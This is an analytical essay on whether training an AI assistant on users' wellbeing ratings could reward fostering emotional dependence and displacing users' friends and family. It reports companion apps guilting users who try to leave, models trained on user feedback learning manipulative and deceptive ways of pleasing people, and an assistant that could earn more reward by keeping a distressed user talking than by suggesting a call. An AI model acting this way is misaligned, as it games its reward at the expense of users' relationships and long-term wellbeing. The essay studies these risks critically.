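# Fostered dependence on an AI assistant as a path to higher reported wellbeing

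## How an assistant could be trained on users' wellbeing ratings

Fostered dependence on an AI assistant is emotional reliance that the assistant's behaviour has increased. The person comes to need the assistant to manage their feelings and is distressed when it is unavailable. "Assistant" here means a general-purpose conversational system such as ChatGPT or Claude, not a companion app built for friendship or romance.

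An assistant trained to raise the wellbeing that its users report could score well by becoming a person's main source of comfort while their outside supports (friends, relatives, colleagues, professionals) fall away, as long as the person keeps answering that they feel fine. This could happen even though reported wellbeing looks like a better goal than clicks or hours of use. Nobody appears to have run the full experiment of training an assistant on wellbeing scores and then following its users' other relationships. The case therefore has to rest on separate pieces of evidence, starting with how training on ratings works.

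### Training on ratings

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. They then train it on examples of good answers, and finally tune it by reinforcement learning, which is the stage that matters here. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how this stage works. Developers give the model a prompt, the model writes responses, and the developers' scoring procedure gives each response a rating, called the reward. Developers then update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

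Suppose the model writes three replies to someone who has quarrelled with a friend, and the replies score 4, 6 and 8. In one common version of the method, the developer subtracts the average from each score, which leaves −2, 0 and +2. The update then makes the third reply more probable and the first less probable, roughly in proportion to those numbers. The calculation doesn't depend on why the third reply scored well, so the update is the same whether that reply was wise or told the user that the friend was entirely to blame.

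Users cannot rate every reply that a model tries out in training, since each user normally sees only one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers commonly get round this. They collect human judgements, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. The paper adds that most collections of such judgements capture short-term preferences. A wellbeing reward would probably work the same way, with a predictor trained on past conversations and the wellbeing scores that followed them.

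Developers also mix several rewards. OpenAI says it rewards responses that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow its published rules of conduct, and that users like. It notes that the weight given to each reward shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI changed the mix in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering.

A score can shape an assistant even if it is not used in this loop. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired responses and their patterns of use. If a company added a wellbeing question to that test and kept whichever candidate scored higher, it would still be selecting for reported wellbeing, but more slowly.

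### Three possible wellbeing rewards

The simplest wellbeing reward is the user's mood rating right after a conversation, given in answer to a question such as "How do you feel now, from 0 to 10?" The rating is easy to collect and clearly tied to one conversation, but it reflects the mood the user arrived in as well as the assistant's effect on it.

Asking users the same question both before and after the conversation, and rewarding the change in their rating, removes that problem. Someone who arrives at 8 and leaves at 8 adds 8 to a reward based on final mood but 0 to a reward based on change. Someone who arrives at 3 and leaves at 6 adds 6 to the first and 3 to the second. A reward based on change therefore comes mostly from relieving distress, and the assistant receives it again each time the same distress returns.

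A periodic questionnaire is the most serious candidate for the reward signal. Every few weeks the user fills in a validated scale, and the reward is the score or its change since last time. This comes closer to measuring how a person's life is going, but each score reflects everything that happened since the last questionnaire. A user might have had forty conversations with the assistant, started a new job and recovered from the flu. To isolate the assistant's effect, the developer would need very many users or would have to randomly assign users to different versions of the assistant.

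The three rewards differ in their measurement window, the time between the assistant's behaviour and the last rating that counts toward its reward. The window is minutes for mood after a chat and days or weeks for a questionnaire. It is feasible to collect answers at different intervals. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial in which 2,028 UK adults rated the model after each conversation and answered further questions weekly and monthly. The researchers used the answers to study people and did not feed them back into the model.

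Many psychotherapists already use such scores to guide treatment. In routine outcome monitoring, patients fill in a short questionnaire before each session, and the therapist compares their scores with the course that similar patients usually follow. If a patient is getting worse or has stalled, the therapist raises it with them or changes the treatment. But the therapist also considers everything else they know about the patient, whereas reinforcement learning uses only the score. Therapists' questionnaires also often cover relationships, and the widely used Outcome Questionnaire-45 has a separate subscale for them.

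### What the usual questionnaires cover

A developer would probably start with the short scales that health researchers already use. WHO-5 is the World Health Organization's five-item wellbeing index. The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) scales screen for depression, and the four-item version also screens for anxiety. The UCLA scale measures loneliness, and the Lubben scale measures the size and closeness of a person's social network.

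| Scale | What the person rates | Period | Items on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | Good spirits, calm, energy, waking rested, interest in daily life | Last two weeks | None |
| PHQ-4 | Nervousness, uncontrolled worry, loss of interest, low mood | Last two weeks | None |
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression, such as poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of death | Last two weeks | None on contact or support |
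| UCLA loneliness scale (20 items, or a short form of 3) | How often the person lacks companionship or feels left out or isolated | No fixed period | Feelings about other people |
| Lubben scale (6-item form) | How many relatives and friends the person hears from, can confide in and could call on for help | Contact at least once a month | All items |

A man might stop phoning his sister and seeing his two close friends, but talk to an assistant every evening, sleep well and feel cheerful. He could get full marks on WHO-5 and report no symptoms on PHQ-4, because neither scale has an item about contact with other people. One PHQ-9 item includes the feeling of having let one's family down, but PHQ-9 does not measure whether he sees his family or anyone else.

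The UCLA scale comes closer to detecting the loss, but it measures a feeling, so if the assistant keeps him company, he may truthfully answer that he seldom lacks companionship. Only the Lubben scale would detect the loss more or less directly, because he would have to count relatives and friends. Even then, his answers to the contact items would stay the same if daily calls became monthly.

The WHO-5 and the PHQ forms work as health researchers intended, and in ordinary life a person who loses their friends will often feel worse and score worse. Using the scores to reward an assistant would be a problem because the assistant can itself comfort the person, who could then lose friends without scoring worse.

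### How many people use assistants for emotional support

Estimates of how common it is to use AI for emotional support depend heavily on whether one counts people or conversations, and counting people gives large numbers. In the pre-trial survey by Kirk and colleagues, whose sample matched the UK census, 33% of adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants were the usual tool (68%, against 5% for AI designed for companionship). *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative US survey in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support.

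Emotional and personal conversations make up a small share of AI assistant use when measured by count. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3% of all interactions, drawing on reports about ChatGPT and Claude. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection.

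These figures are compatible. If a third of users each gave a tenth of their conversations to emotional matters, about 3% of all conversations would be emotional. Neither figure alone shows whether emotional use is marginal or dominant, because one is a share of conversations and the other is a share of users.

Wider definitions raise the share of conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations. Roughly 6% sought advice on what the person should do in their own life, and 12% of those were about relationships, which is a little under 1% of all the conversations. The Russian site The Geek gives a much higher figure in *Люди всё чаще доверяют ChatGPT личную жизнь. В OpenAI заметили тревожную тенденцию*, which relays a New York Times report on internal OpenAI documents. By its account, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations concern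 life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and dealing with other people. That would be several times Anthropic's share. The two companies may have different users or define the categories differently, and the second-hand figure deserves less weight until OpenAI publishes its own.

Sorting conversations by topic may also miss much of the emotional support in them. Shi and colleagues argue that such support commonly arises during practical work, as when someone asks for help with a tense email and starts to vent about the colleague who will receive it. A classifier would reasonably label that conversation as writing. If they are right, a wellbeing reward would affect far more conversations than those that users start for comfort.

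### What developers say they optimize

OpenAI's public statements have shifted their emphasis from users' immediate approval toward longer-term benefit. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not define the term or specify a period. Then, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits are a weak guide to benefit, since a person who comes back every evening because they cannot settle without the assistant counts the same as one who comes back because it helps with their work.

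More recent work relies on written standards. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a paper from OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for meeting written criteria in each training conversation. The criteria came from fifteen traits, such as honesty and the protection of human agency. The paper states that good behaviour should not be reduced to an individual user's short-term satisfaction.

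Anthropic takes a similar route. In December 2025 it explained that, when training Claude for sensitive conversations, it defines an appropriate answer using feedback from real people about how Claude should act and data it generates from its own view of Claude's character. It sets out that view in *Claude's Constitution*, which directs Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing and to avoid encouraging reliance that the person would not endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations "feeling better off". If that aim were used alone, as a survey question, it would amount to the reward for users' mood after a conversation, but the document includes it alongside the other aims.

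Anthropic uses the constitution in training through automated grading. For relationship advice, it had Claude write two responses to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the behaviour matched the constitution. Such a grader can penalise a reply that belittles the user's friends, while a mood score might not. However, the grader has only the text, and Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whom the user would otherwise have asked.

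Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly described training a model directly on users' wellbeing scores, though other developers may do things differently. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026), one proposal in this direction, argues that human flourishing, including its relational side, should become a primary success criterion for AI. It also stresses that its framework is not a ready-made reward function and that gains in one part of life should not hide losses in another.

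The data for such a reward would not be hard to collect either. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) is a survey of about 2,000 Claude users. According to News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), 2,192 people answered questions about life satisfaction, capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships in March, and 624 of them answered again in September. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* (2026) reports that the researchers compared the scores with active minutes, days of use and numbers of conversations, and that 10% of participants said they had used AI to process their emotions. The study was observational, and it covered relationships, which WHO-5 does not. But only 28% of the original participants completed the second round, so a reward built on a survey like this would reflect the people still willing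 to answer six months later, who may not be those who had come to depend on the assistant most.

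## What emotional dependence is, and when it harms a contented user

Emotional dependence on an AI assistant requires both needing the assistant and feeling distress without it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe every night meets neither condition. Someone who can't sleep after an argument until they have talked it through with ChatGPT meets the first, and if an outage leaves them frantic, they also meet the second.

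### Telling dependence apart from reliance, attachment and addiction

| Term | Meaning | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Practical reliance | Handing a task or a judgement to the assistant | Having it draft every difficult email |
| Heavy use | Many hours or many conversations | Three hours of coding help a day |
| Attachment | A bond in which someone seeks closeness, turns to the other for comfort, draws the confidence to explore from them, and suffers when separated | Going to a job interview more bravely after a talk with the assistant, and missing it on holiday |
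| Emotional dependence | Needing the assistant to manage one's feelings, with distress when it is unavailable | Being unable to settle after bad news without it |
| Addiction | Losing control over use that crowds out the rest of life and continues despite harm | Chatting until 4 a.m. before exams, after several attempts to stop |

Some researchers include harm in their definition of dependence. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, uses "dependence" only for use that shows impaired control or damages a person's functioning. The definition in the table leaves harm out to keep open the question of whether dependence harms a person who is content with it.

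What people disclose to an AI is a poor guide to whether they depend on it. In their rules for classifying real conversations, Sharma and colleagues warn against inferring attachment just because a user talks about trauma, money trouble or a failing marriage. They count attachment only if the user also needs the AI's responses emotionally or describes the two of them as being in a relationship. Time spent with the AI is not a much better guide. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can be casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a person's main way of regulating their emotions.

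Attachment is the hardest of these to separate from dependence, since both involve comfort in distress and pain at separation. The difference is what psychologists call a secure base, which gives a person the confidence to explore. A toddler who has one, for example, will wander off across the playground. *Human-AI attachment* describes the classical standard, which requires an attachment figure to provide this confidence as well as comfort. An assistant that soothed someone every evening but never made it easier for them to face other people would be worrying, because it would offer comfort without a secure base.

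Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied the classical standard to the evidence in a 2026 review for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026) describes the review in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. The team examined 12 studies, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints, and kept physical robots separate from chatbots. They concluded that people form bonds that matter to them, but that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review is limited because the team lost the logs of their original search and had to reconstruct the set of studies. They do not claim the set is complete, and the literature it covers ends in 2025.

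Attachment may also be present even when it hasn't been shown. And an assistant could foster dependence that meets neither of the review's standards. A person may be unable to calm down alone and be letting friendships lapse, without having a secure base in the assistant or having lost control of their use.

Most of the evidence on chatbot addiction describes people who believe they have it. UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared they were. Some could not stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, or saw their work and studies suffer. Because the researchers selected posts by people with this worry, the analysis can't be used to estimate how common addiction is. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux,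 2025) rejects the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" for lack of evidence that users' lives are impaired. Both could be right if a few people have serious problems and addiction questionnaires also count many who don't.

### How researchers measure it

Most studies use questionnaires. Two typical items from *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, are "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" and "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available". The first comes close to the distress in the definition of emotional dependence, but a programmer with a deadline could agree with the second for purely practical reasons. The scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) is more specific, with items such as "I feel this AI plays an indispensable role in my emotional life".

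A person who has never been without the assistant also has to guess when asked how they would feel about losing access, and may overestimate or underestimate how much they would mind.

In research on AI dependence, the terms often don't match what is measured. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that some treated dependence and addiction as synonyms while others distinguished them. One study of "reliance" actually examined emotional bonding. More than half of the studies sampled college or university students, and nearly all used surveys, mostly taken at a single point in time. These problems make headline figures hard to interpret. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence, a category probably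 too broad to identify the users in difficulty.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. They call reliance "overreliance" when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, and they record harm separately. They found signs of overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations (about 72) and observable harm in 10.5% (about 12).

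The second figure could be too low, because a transcript shows harm only if the user mentions it, and a man who has stopped seeing his friends may not bring it up. Many of the histories were also short. The median history covered roughly two and a half hours among donors whose files had usable dates, before the researchers removed pure role-play.

### What the assistant causes and what was there already

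An assistant's behaviour, such as telling users that it missed them, fosters dependence if the same person would have become less dependent on a version without that behaviour. The fostered dependence is the difference between the two cases, so it excludes any dependence that would have arisen anyway because a patient listener is always available.

An article from Harvard describes an audit of five major companion apps. When users signalled that they were about to leave, all five apps used what the business researcher Julian De Freitas calls emotional manipulation. Some replies made users feel guilty for leaving, and others implied that they weren't free to leave.

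Most cases are less obvious. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, and found that many of these relationships had begun by accident, during practical use. The assistant may still have fostered the bond, since its manner of speaking can draw people in even if nobody, including the developer, planned it.

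Measuring displacement also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the assistant. Suppose a man met his friends four times a month before he began confiding in an assistant, and a year later he meets them once a month. He has also moved to night shifts, which alone would have cut the meetings to two. The assistant has displaced one meeting a month, though a before-and-after comparison would suggest three.

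Compensation is the opposite pattern, in which the person turns to the assistant because they already lacked support. The two patterns can't be distinguished with a single survey. Dolan mentions a study of students using Replika in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the chatbot. Those results are consistent with lonely students seeking out the app, but also with the app making students lonelier.

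### Four cases

A housebound widower who has no visitors, talks to an assistant every evening and dreads its outages is emotionally dependent on it, but he uses it to compensate for a lack of company, and it displaces no visits. The dependence would start to harm him if a neighbour offered to visit on Thursdays and he declined because he was comfortable as he was. His contact with other people would still be zero, so defining displacement only as a drop in contact would miss the loss. It is better to compare his contact with what it would have been without the assistant.

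How badly a contented user would take losing the assistant depends partly on what else he has. In *Living with a robot at home*, a study of assistive robots, one resident who had seen other people through the robot mourned its loss: "I have a friend and he left." Another, who had used the robot for video visits with his family, didn't mind losing it because he had a telephone by his bed.

A parent is up at 3 a.m. with a baby who won't stop crying. The assistant suggests a few things to try and says that this phase usually passes, and the parent calms down. Nobody would call this dependence, even after twenty nights. If the parent would otherwise have woken the other parent, the assistant has displaced some human support, but both adults may be grateful for it, so displacement is not always harmful. There is more reason for concern if the parent also begins to take every worry to the assistant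 during the day, when a sister or a health visitor would pick up the phone.

The student rehearses a painful conversation with the assistant and then phones a friend. Here the assistant works much like a secure base, because using it leads to human contact. This could still turn into dependence if the student became unable to phone anyone without rehearsing first. Evidence from England suggests that young people usually use an assistant alongside other help. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students. Only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those also had help from friends, family or professionals. About two thirds of them still wanted more support, which fits compensation better than displacement, though one survey can't show whether their other help had begun to shrink.

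The fourth person has stopped seeing a therapist since starting to talk to an assistant. The assistant may have displaced the therapist, but people also leave therapy because it costs too much, because they dislike the therapist or because they are better. Even if the assistant did cause the change, the person may not be dependent on it. They may find it cheaper and less demanding than therapy, and not mind when it is offline. They may also feel better for a while after stopping, because some effective treatments are unpleasant. In exposure therapy for anxiety, for example, patients deliberately face what frightens them.

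The widower is dependent on the assistant, though it has not displaced his contact with other people. The patient may have lost an important support without being dependent. A developer would have to check for both dependence and a fall in human contact to detect both cases.

### How dependence could harm a contented person

The man in the earlier example talks to an assistant every evening and no longer phones his sister or sees his friends. There are three main reasons to think he may be worse off even though he is cheerful.

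Friendship may be good for people apart from how it makes them feel. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would not plug in for life. If they are right, something besides experience matters to how well a life goes. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, usually including knowledge, achievement and close relationships, are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. On such a theory, the man has lost something even though he does not feel the loss.

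The comparison with Nozick's machine is imperfect because the man is not deceived. He knows he is talking to software, and the conversations really happen. The argument has to be that the assistant cannot give him what a friend gives. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) provides the best grounds for this claim. It compares chatbots with research findings on close human relationships. Chatbots do well on frequent and varied conversation, and users often feel supported. But a chatbot has no tangible needs for the user to attend to, so the user misses the benefits of making sacrifices for someone, and knowing the user does not substantially change the chatbot. Smith and colleagues also list poor memory as a defect and expect technology to fix it, but even perfect memory would not affect their point about needs.

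In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about the real life they would return to, roughly half chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be reluctance to change, which weakens Nozick's argument. But the contented man's wish to carry on as he is may also be partly reluctance to change.

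The next reason concerns adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink to fit what is available. The standard example is the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Economists and philosophers, including Amartya Sen, have used the idea to explain why severely deprived people may report being satisfied, and why their satisfaction should not settle whether they are doing well. The man might likewise say, and believe, that he was never much of a people person, when his desire for company faded as he got out of practice.

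This argument can easily be applied too broadly. People who become disabled often report much higher wellbeing than outsiders expect, and it would be insulting to tell them that they have merely lowered their standards. Adapting to a loss can be a sane response. The cause of the narrowing seems to matter. The widower did not choose his narrow life and has made the best of it. If an assistant's behaviour narrowed the other man's life and his wants then shrank to fit, that behaviour produced the contentment that is supposed to justify it.

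### Losing the assistant

The remaining reason dependence can harm a contented user doesn't rely on a theory of what is good for people. The company can change or shut down the product the user depends on, and the user will then be unhappy by their own account.

Users who depend emotionally on a chatbot can be hurt when it changes. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study by De Freitas and colleagues, who classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which reportedly seemed colder and less flattering than its predecessor. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had turned into someone else.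 Among the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

Other studies describe similar reactions. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the shutdown of a companion app called Soulmate, after which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of people whose AI companion had changed or disappeared. People in these studies described separation distress and depressive symptoms, often in the language of death. Some exported their old conversations and tried to rebuild the companion on another platform. Some may find the grief harder to get over because people around them don't see it as legitimate.

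Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with an unusually strong interest in the subject. Reddit users choose whether to post, angry users post more, and a classifier can mislabel complaints about a worse product as sadness. De Freitas stresses that his team measured language and made no clinical assessments, and that the users who reacted most strongly may already have had fewer friends. The ChatGPT result still matters because it concerns a general-purpose assistant, although the shift was about half as large as the one for Replika.

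Grief alone does not show that the bond was unhealthy, since people also grieve for spouses and dogs after healthy bonds. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens the reactions to Replika's change to withdrawal from an addiction, whereas De Freitas says that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, though it leaves them exposed to what the company does.

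Losing an assistant differs from a bereavement because one decision can take the same comfort from a great many people on the same day, and because someone whose friendships have lapsed has fewer people to turn to afterwards. Nobody has the data to say whether this harm outweighs the earlier benefit. Suppose that a user's life satisfaction would be 6 out of 10 without the assistant, and that the assistant raises it to 7 for two years, a gain of 24 point-months. If losing the assistant then lowers it to 3 for six months, the loss is 18 point-months, which leaves a net gain of 6. If recovery takes a year because the user has no friends left to help, the loss is 36, which leaves a net loss of 12. Outside support affects the result mainly by changing how long recovery takes.

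### The case for leaving contented users alone

Suppose that the loss never comes. The company keeps the service going, or the man runs a model on his own computer, and he remains satisfied with his life until he dies. Subjective theories of wellbeing hold that how well someone's life goes depends on their own attitudes, such as whether they are satisfied or get what they want. On a simple theory of this kind, he has lost nothing, because he never suffers and none of his wishes goes unmet.

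This is a serious position. Someone has to write an objective list, and the people who do tend to be sociable and educated and to value what people like them have. Hermits have lived alone by choice in many cultures, and most of us would hesitate to say that they all misjudged their own good. The man's friends may have been tiring, or his sister cruel. People give up friendships for a demanding career, a religious order or a new marriage, and we may regret it, but we don't think an outsider should step in. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not sufficient reason to override their choices, partly because they usually know more about it than anyone else does. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also found that many in the Reddit community reported a net benefit to their lives from these systems, and few reported harm.

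Even on a subjective theory of wellbeing, the man's contentment does not show that his dependence is harmless. His present contentment is weak evidence that he will stay satisfied. His sister's wellbeing counts too, and she may miss him. Some subjective theories are also stricter. The philosopher L. W. Sumner holds that satisfaction shows a person's good only if it is informed and autonomous, so on his account it matters how the man came to be satisfied.

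It would be paternalistic for an assistant to refuse to comfort the widower, or to end each conversation by nagging him to join a club, because that would overrule him. A developer that declines to reward its model for becoming people's main comfort overrules nobody, because users never asked for that training. The developer must reward something, but Mill's argument for respecting users' decisions doesn't justify choosing a reward that changes those decisions.

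### Would the person endorse it on reflection?

Anthropic's constitution for Claude proposes a middle position: reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This idea has a long history in philosophy. In 1971, Harry Frankfurt wrote about people who want a drug and also want not to want it. Their craving is in one sense not their own, whereas people who approve of what they want have no such conflict. The test doesn't require a list of what is good for people, and it leaves the final judgment to the user. The parent at 3 a.m. and the student would surely endorse what they do, and the widower probably would. The patient's answer might depend on whether they knew what the rest of the therapy could have done for them.

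It is harder to say who applies the test, because the word "would" makes it hypothetical and somebody has to guess the answer. The assistant can base a guess only on what the user has told it. If it was also trained on wellbeing scores, training may have favoured a generous guess, since users who hear that their reliance is healthy probably feel better. Asking the user avoids the guesswork, but the answer may depend on when they are asked. Someone may approve of their reliance just after being comforted, and doubt it when nobody has called for a month. The urge to return can also grow without the enjoyment growing, in which case users who approve because they keep coming back are misreading their own behaviour.

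The assistant may also have shaped the man's endorsement. If it has spent a year agreeing that his friends never understood him, he will draw on that belief when he reflects on his life and conclude that he is better off. Asking what he would have said before he started doesn't solve this, because people often learn the value of something only by having it. For example, few new parents would want their former selves to decide whether they should have had children.

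John Christman, a philosopher of autonomy, offers a more promising repair. He argued in the 1990s that what matters is whether a person would resist the way their desire came about if they paid attention to it. To test this, someone would tell the man that the assistant talks to him as it does because the developer tried many ways of responding and kept those that led people to report feeling better, including the ones that led them to see less of their friends. His endorsement deserves respect if he carries on untroubled, but not if he feels tricked. He could also spend a few weeks without the assistant before being asked, long enough for the first distress to pass. Few users would go through all this, and a developer could not do it for millions of them, but it might test a sample and learn which of the assistant's behaviours people reject once they know where they came from.

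### What psychotherapists do about dependence

Psychotherapists have long dealt with patients who depend on them, and many regard some dependence as normal, even useful, since a frightened patient may need to rely on someone before trying anything new. Therapists also face a version of the developer's incentive, because a private therapist earns more when patients stay longer. The profession counters this incentive with supervision, fixed-length treatments and written rules. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the patient no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it.

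Therapists who plan an ending usually raise it well in advance. They may space sessions further apart, review what the patient has learned to do alone, and agree on whom the patient will call if things go wrong. Some treatments also set rules for contact between sessions. In dialectical behaviour therapy, which Marsha Linehan developed for people who harm themselves, patients can phone their therapist for coaching in a crisis. After they hurt themselves, though, the standard rule allows no extra calls for 24 hours, except as needed to keep them alive. Linehan wanted to avoid rewarding self-harm with the therapist's attention. No such rule applies to an assistant that responds at any hour, and most warmly to the worst distress.

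Ending the relationship makes less sense with a general-purpose assistant. The person who has recovered from a divorce still wants help with a spreadsheet, so at most they would stop using the assistant for comfort and keep using it for everything else. Even that would be cruel to the widower. He is more like someone with a long-term carer than a patient in a course of therapy, and a good care service owes him continuity and a replacement when the carer leaves.

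Planning for interruptions is easier to carry over from therapy to AI. The same ethics code expects psychologists to make reasonable efforts to plan for their own illness, death or relocation, so that patients aren't left without care. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues suggest that the lack of clear procedures for ending an AI companion may add to users' disorientation. Notice alone does not seem to be enough. According to Boles, OpenAI had advertised the move to GPT-5 ahead of time, and the share of negative posts still rose by 13 percentage points. A retiring therapist also gives notice, but uses the remaining sessions to help each patient find someone else.

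## Why a wellbeing reward can favour displacing other people

An assistant trained on wellbeing ratings would tend to displace its users' friends and family if five premises are true. The evidence for them is uneven, and any of them could be false.

1. Ratings mostly register relief close to the conversation. This holds by design for a mood question at the end of a chat, and less certainly for a questionnaire about the past two weeks. In the month-long UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people talked to relationship-seeking versions of a model, which simulated emotion and showed investment in the user. They felt better after each chat than people who talked to relationship-avoiding versions, by about 2.5 percentage points, but after a month the two groups' emotional health did not detectably differ. The premise would be false if the ratings that a developer collects turned out to predict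 how users and their relationships are doing a year later.

2. Some behaviours raise both ratings and dependence. The relationship-seeking versions in the same trial also made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points. Participants liked a moderate dose of relationship-seeking best, and a moderate dose also produced the most attachment, so a search for the best-liked version would end close to the most attaching one. To overturn this premise, later trials would have to find that the two effects come apart in current models, with the best-rated behaviours leaving dependence unchanged or lowering it.

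3. Dependence weakens outside supports. The evidence is thinnest here. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) draws on users' own stories and concludes that effortless company from a chatbot can lead people to invest less time in human relationships. But one user it quotes had gone years without kind human contact before turning to the chatbot, which sounds like compensation. In the UK trial, a month of relationship-seeking AI made no detectable difference to a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. A longer randomized trial would refute the premise if it raised dependence and left people's contact with friends unchanged.

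4. The loss comes late, goes unmeasured or gets blamed on something else. Friendships usually lapse over months, and WHO-5 would register the lapse only if it made the person feel worse. Someone whose friends have stopped ringing may put it down to the friends, then bring the hurt to the assistant, which earns a good rating for soothing it. The premise would be false if scores fell soon after people began to lose contact, and clearly enough for the developer to trace the fall to the assistant.

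5. Training can find and keep such behaviours. To find one, the model has to produce it now and then among the replies it tries out. To keep it, the reply has to score above the alternatives once the developer has added in the rewards for honesty, safety and the rest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that models trained on feedback from simulated users do pick up harmful ways of pleasing them. Repeated training runs on real wellbeing ratings that produced no rise in dependence would be strong evidence against the premise.

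Even if dependence leaves friendships intact, training could still foster dependence, and users could still suffer when the company changes the product. But if losing friends promptly lowered the scores, training would penalise whatever caused the loss, and a wellbeing reward would protect people's friendships.

### How displacement can earn reward

Suppose a woman opens a chat after a row with her brother and rates her mood at 40 out of 100. If the assistant suggests that she ring a friend, she closes the chat at 45, makes the call, and is at 65 an hour later. If the assistant keeps her talking, she closes the chat at 58. When the reward is the change in mood over the chat, suggesting the call scores 5 and keeping her talking scores 18. The call would have left her better off, but the reward misses the friend's help because it comes after the last rating.

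A reward based on her mood the next morning would credit the assistant for suggesting she call a friend, if the call went well. But the friend might be out, or tired, or take the brother's side, so the suggestion is riskier than a patient reply, which is fairly sure to help a little. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar effect in models trained on users' approval, where rewarding each turn favours staying agreeable and keeping the conversation going. They argue for a different kind of assistant and did not run an experiment on this point.

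An assistant can also make human conversation feel laborious without criticising anyone's friends. It answers immediately at any hour and has no troubles of its own to discuss. Shi and colleagues argue that returning to human support, which is variable and makes demands, then seems harder by comparison. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) similarly argues that frictionless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their relationships, so they find ordinary friction harder to tolerate and easier to avoid. Both mainly describe a possible mechanism rather than measure it, though Shi and colleagues cite a 28-day trial in which people's stated preferences shifted from humans toward AI.

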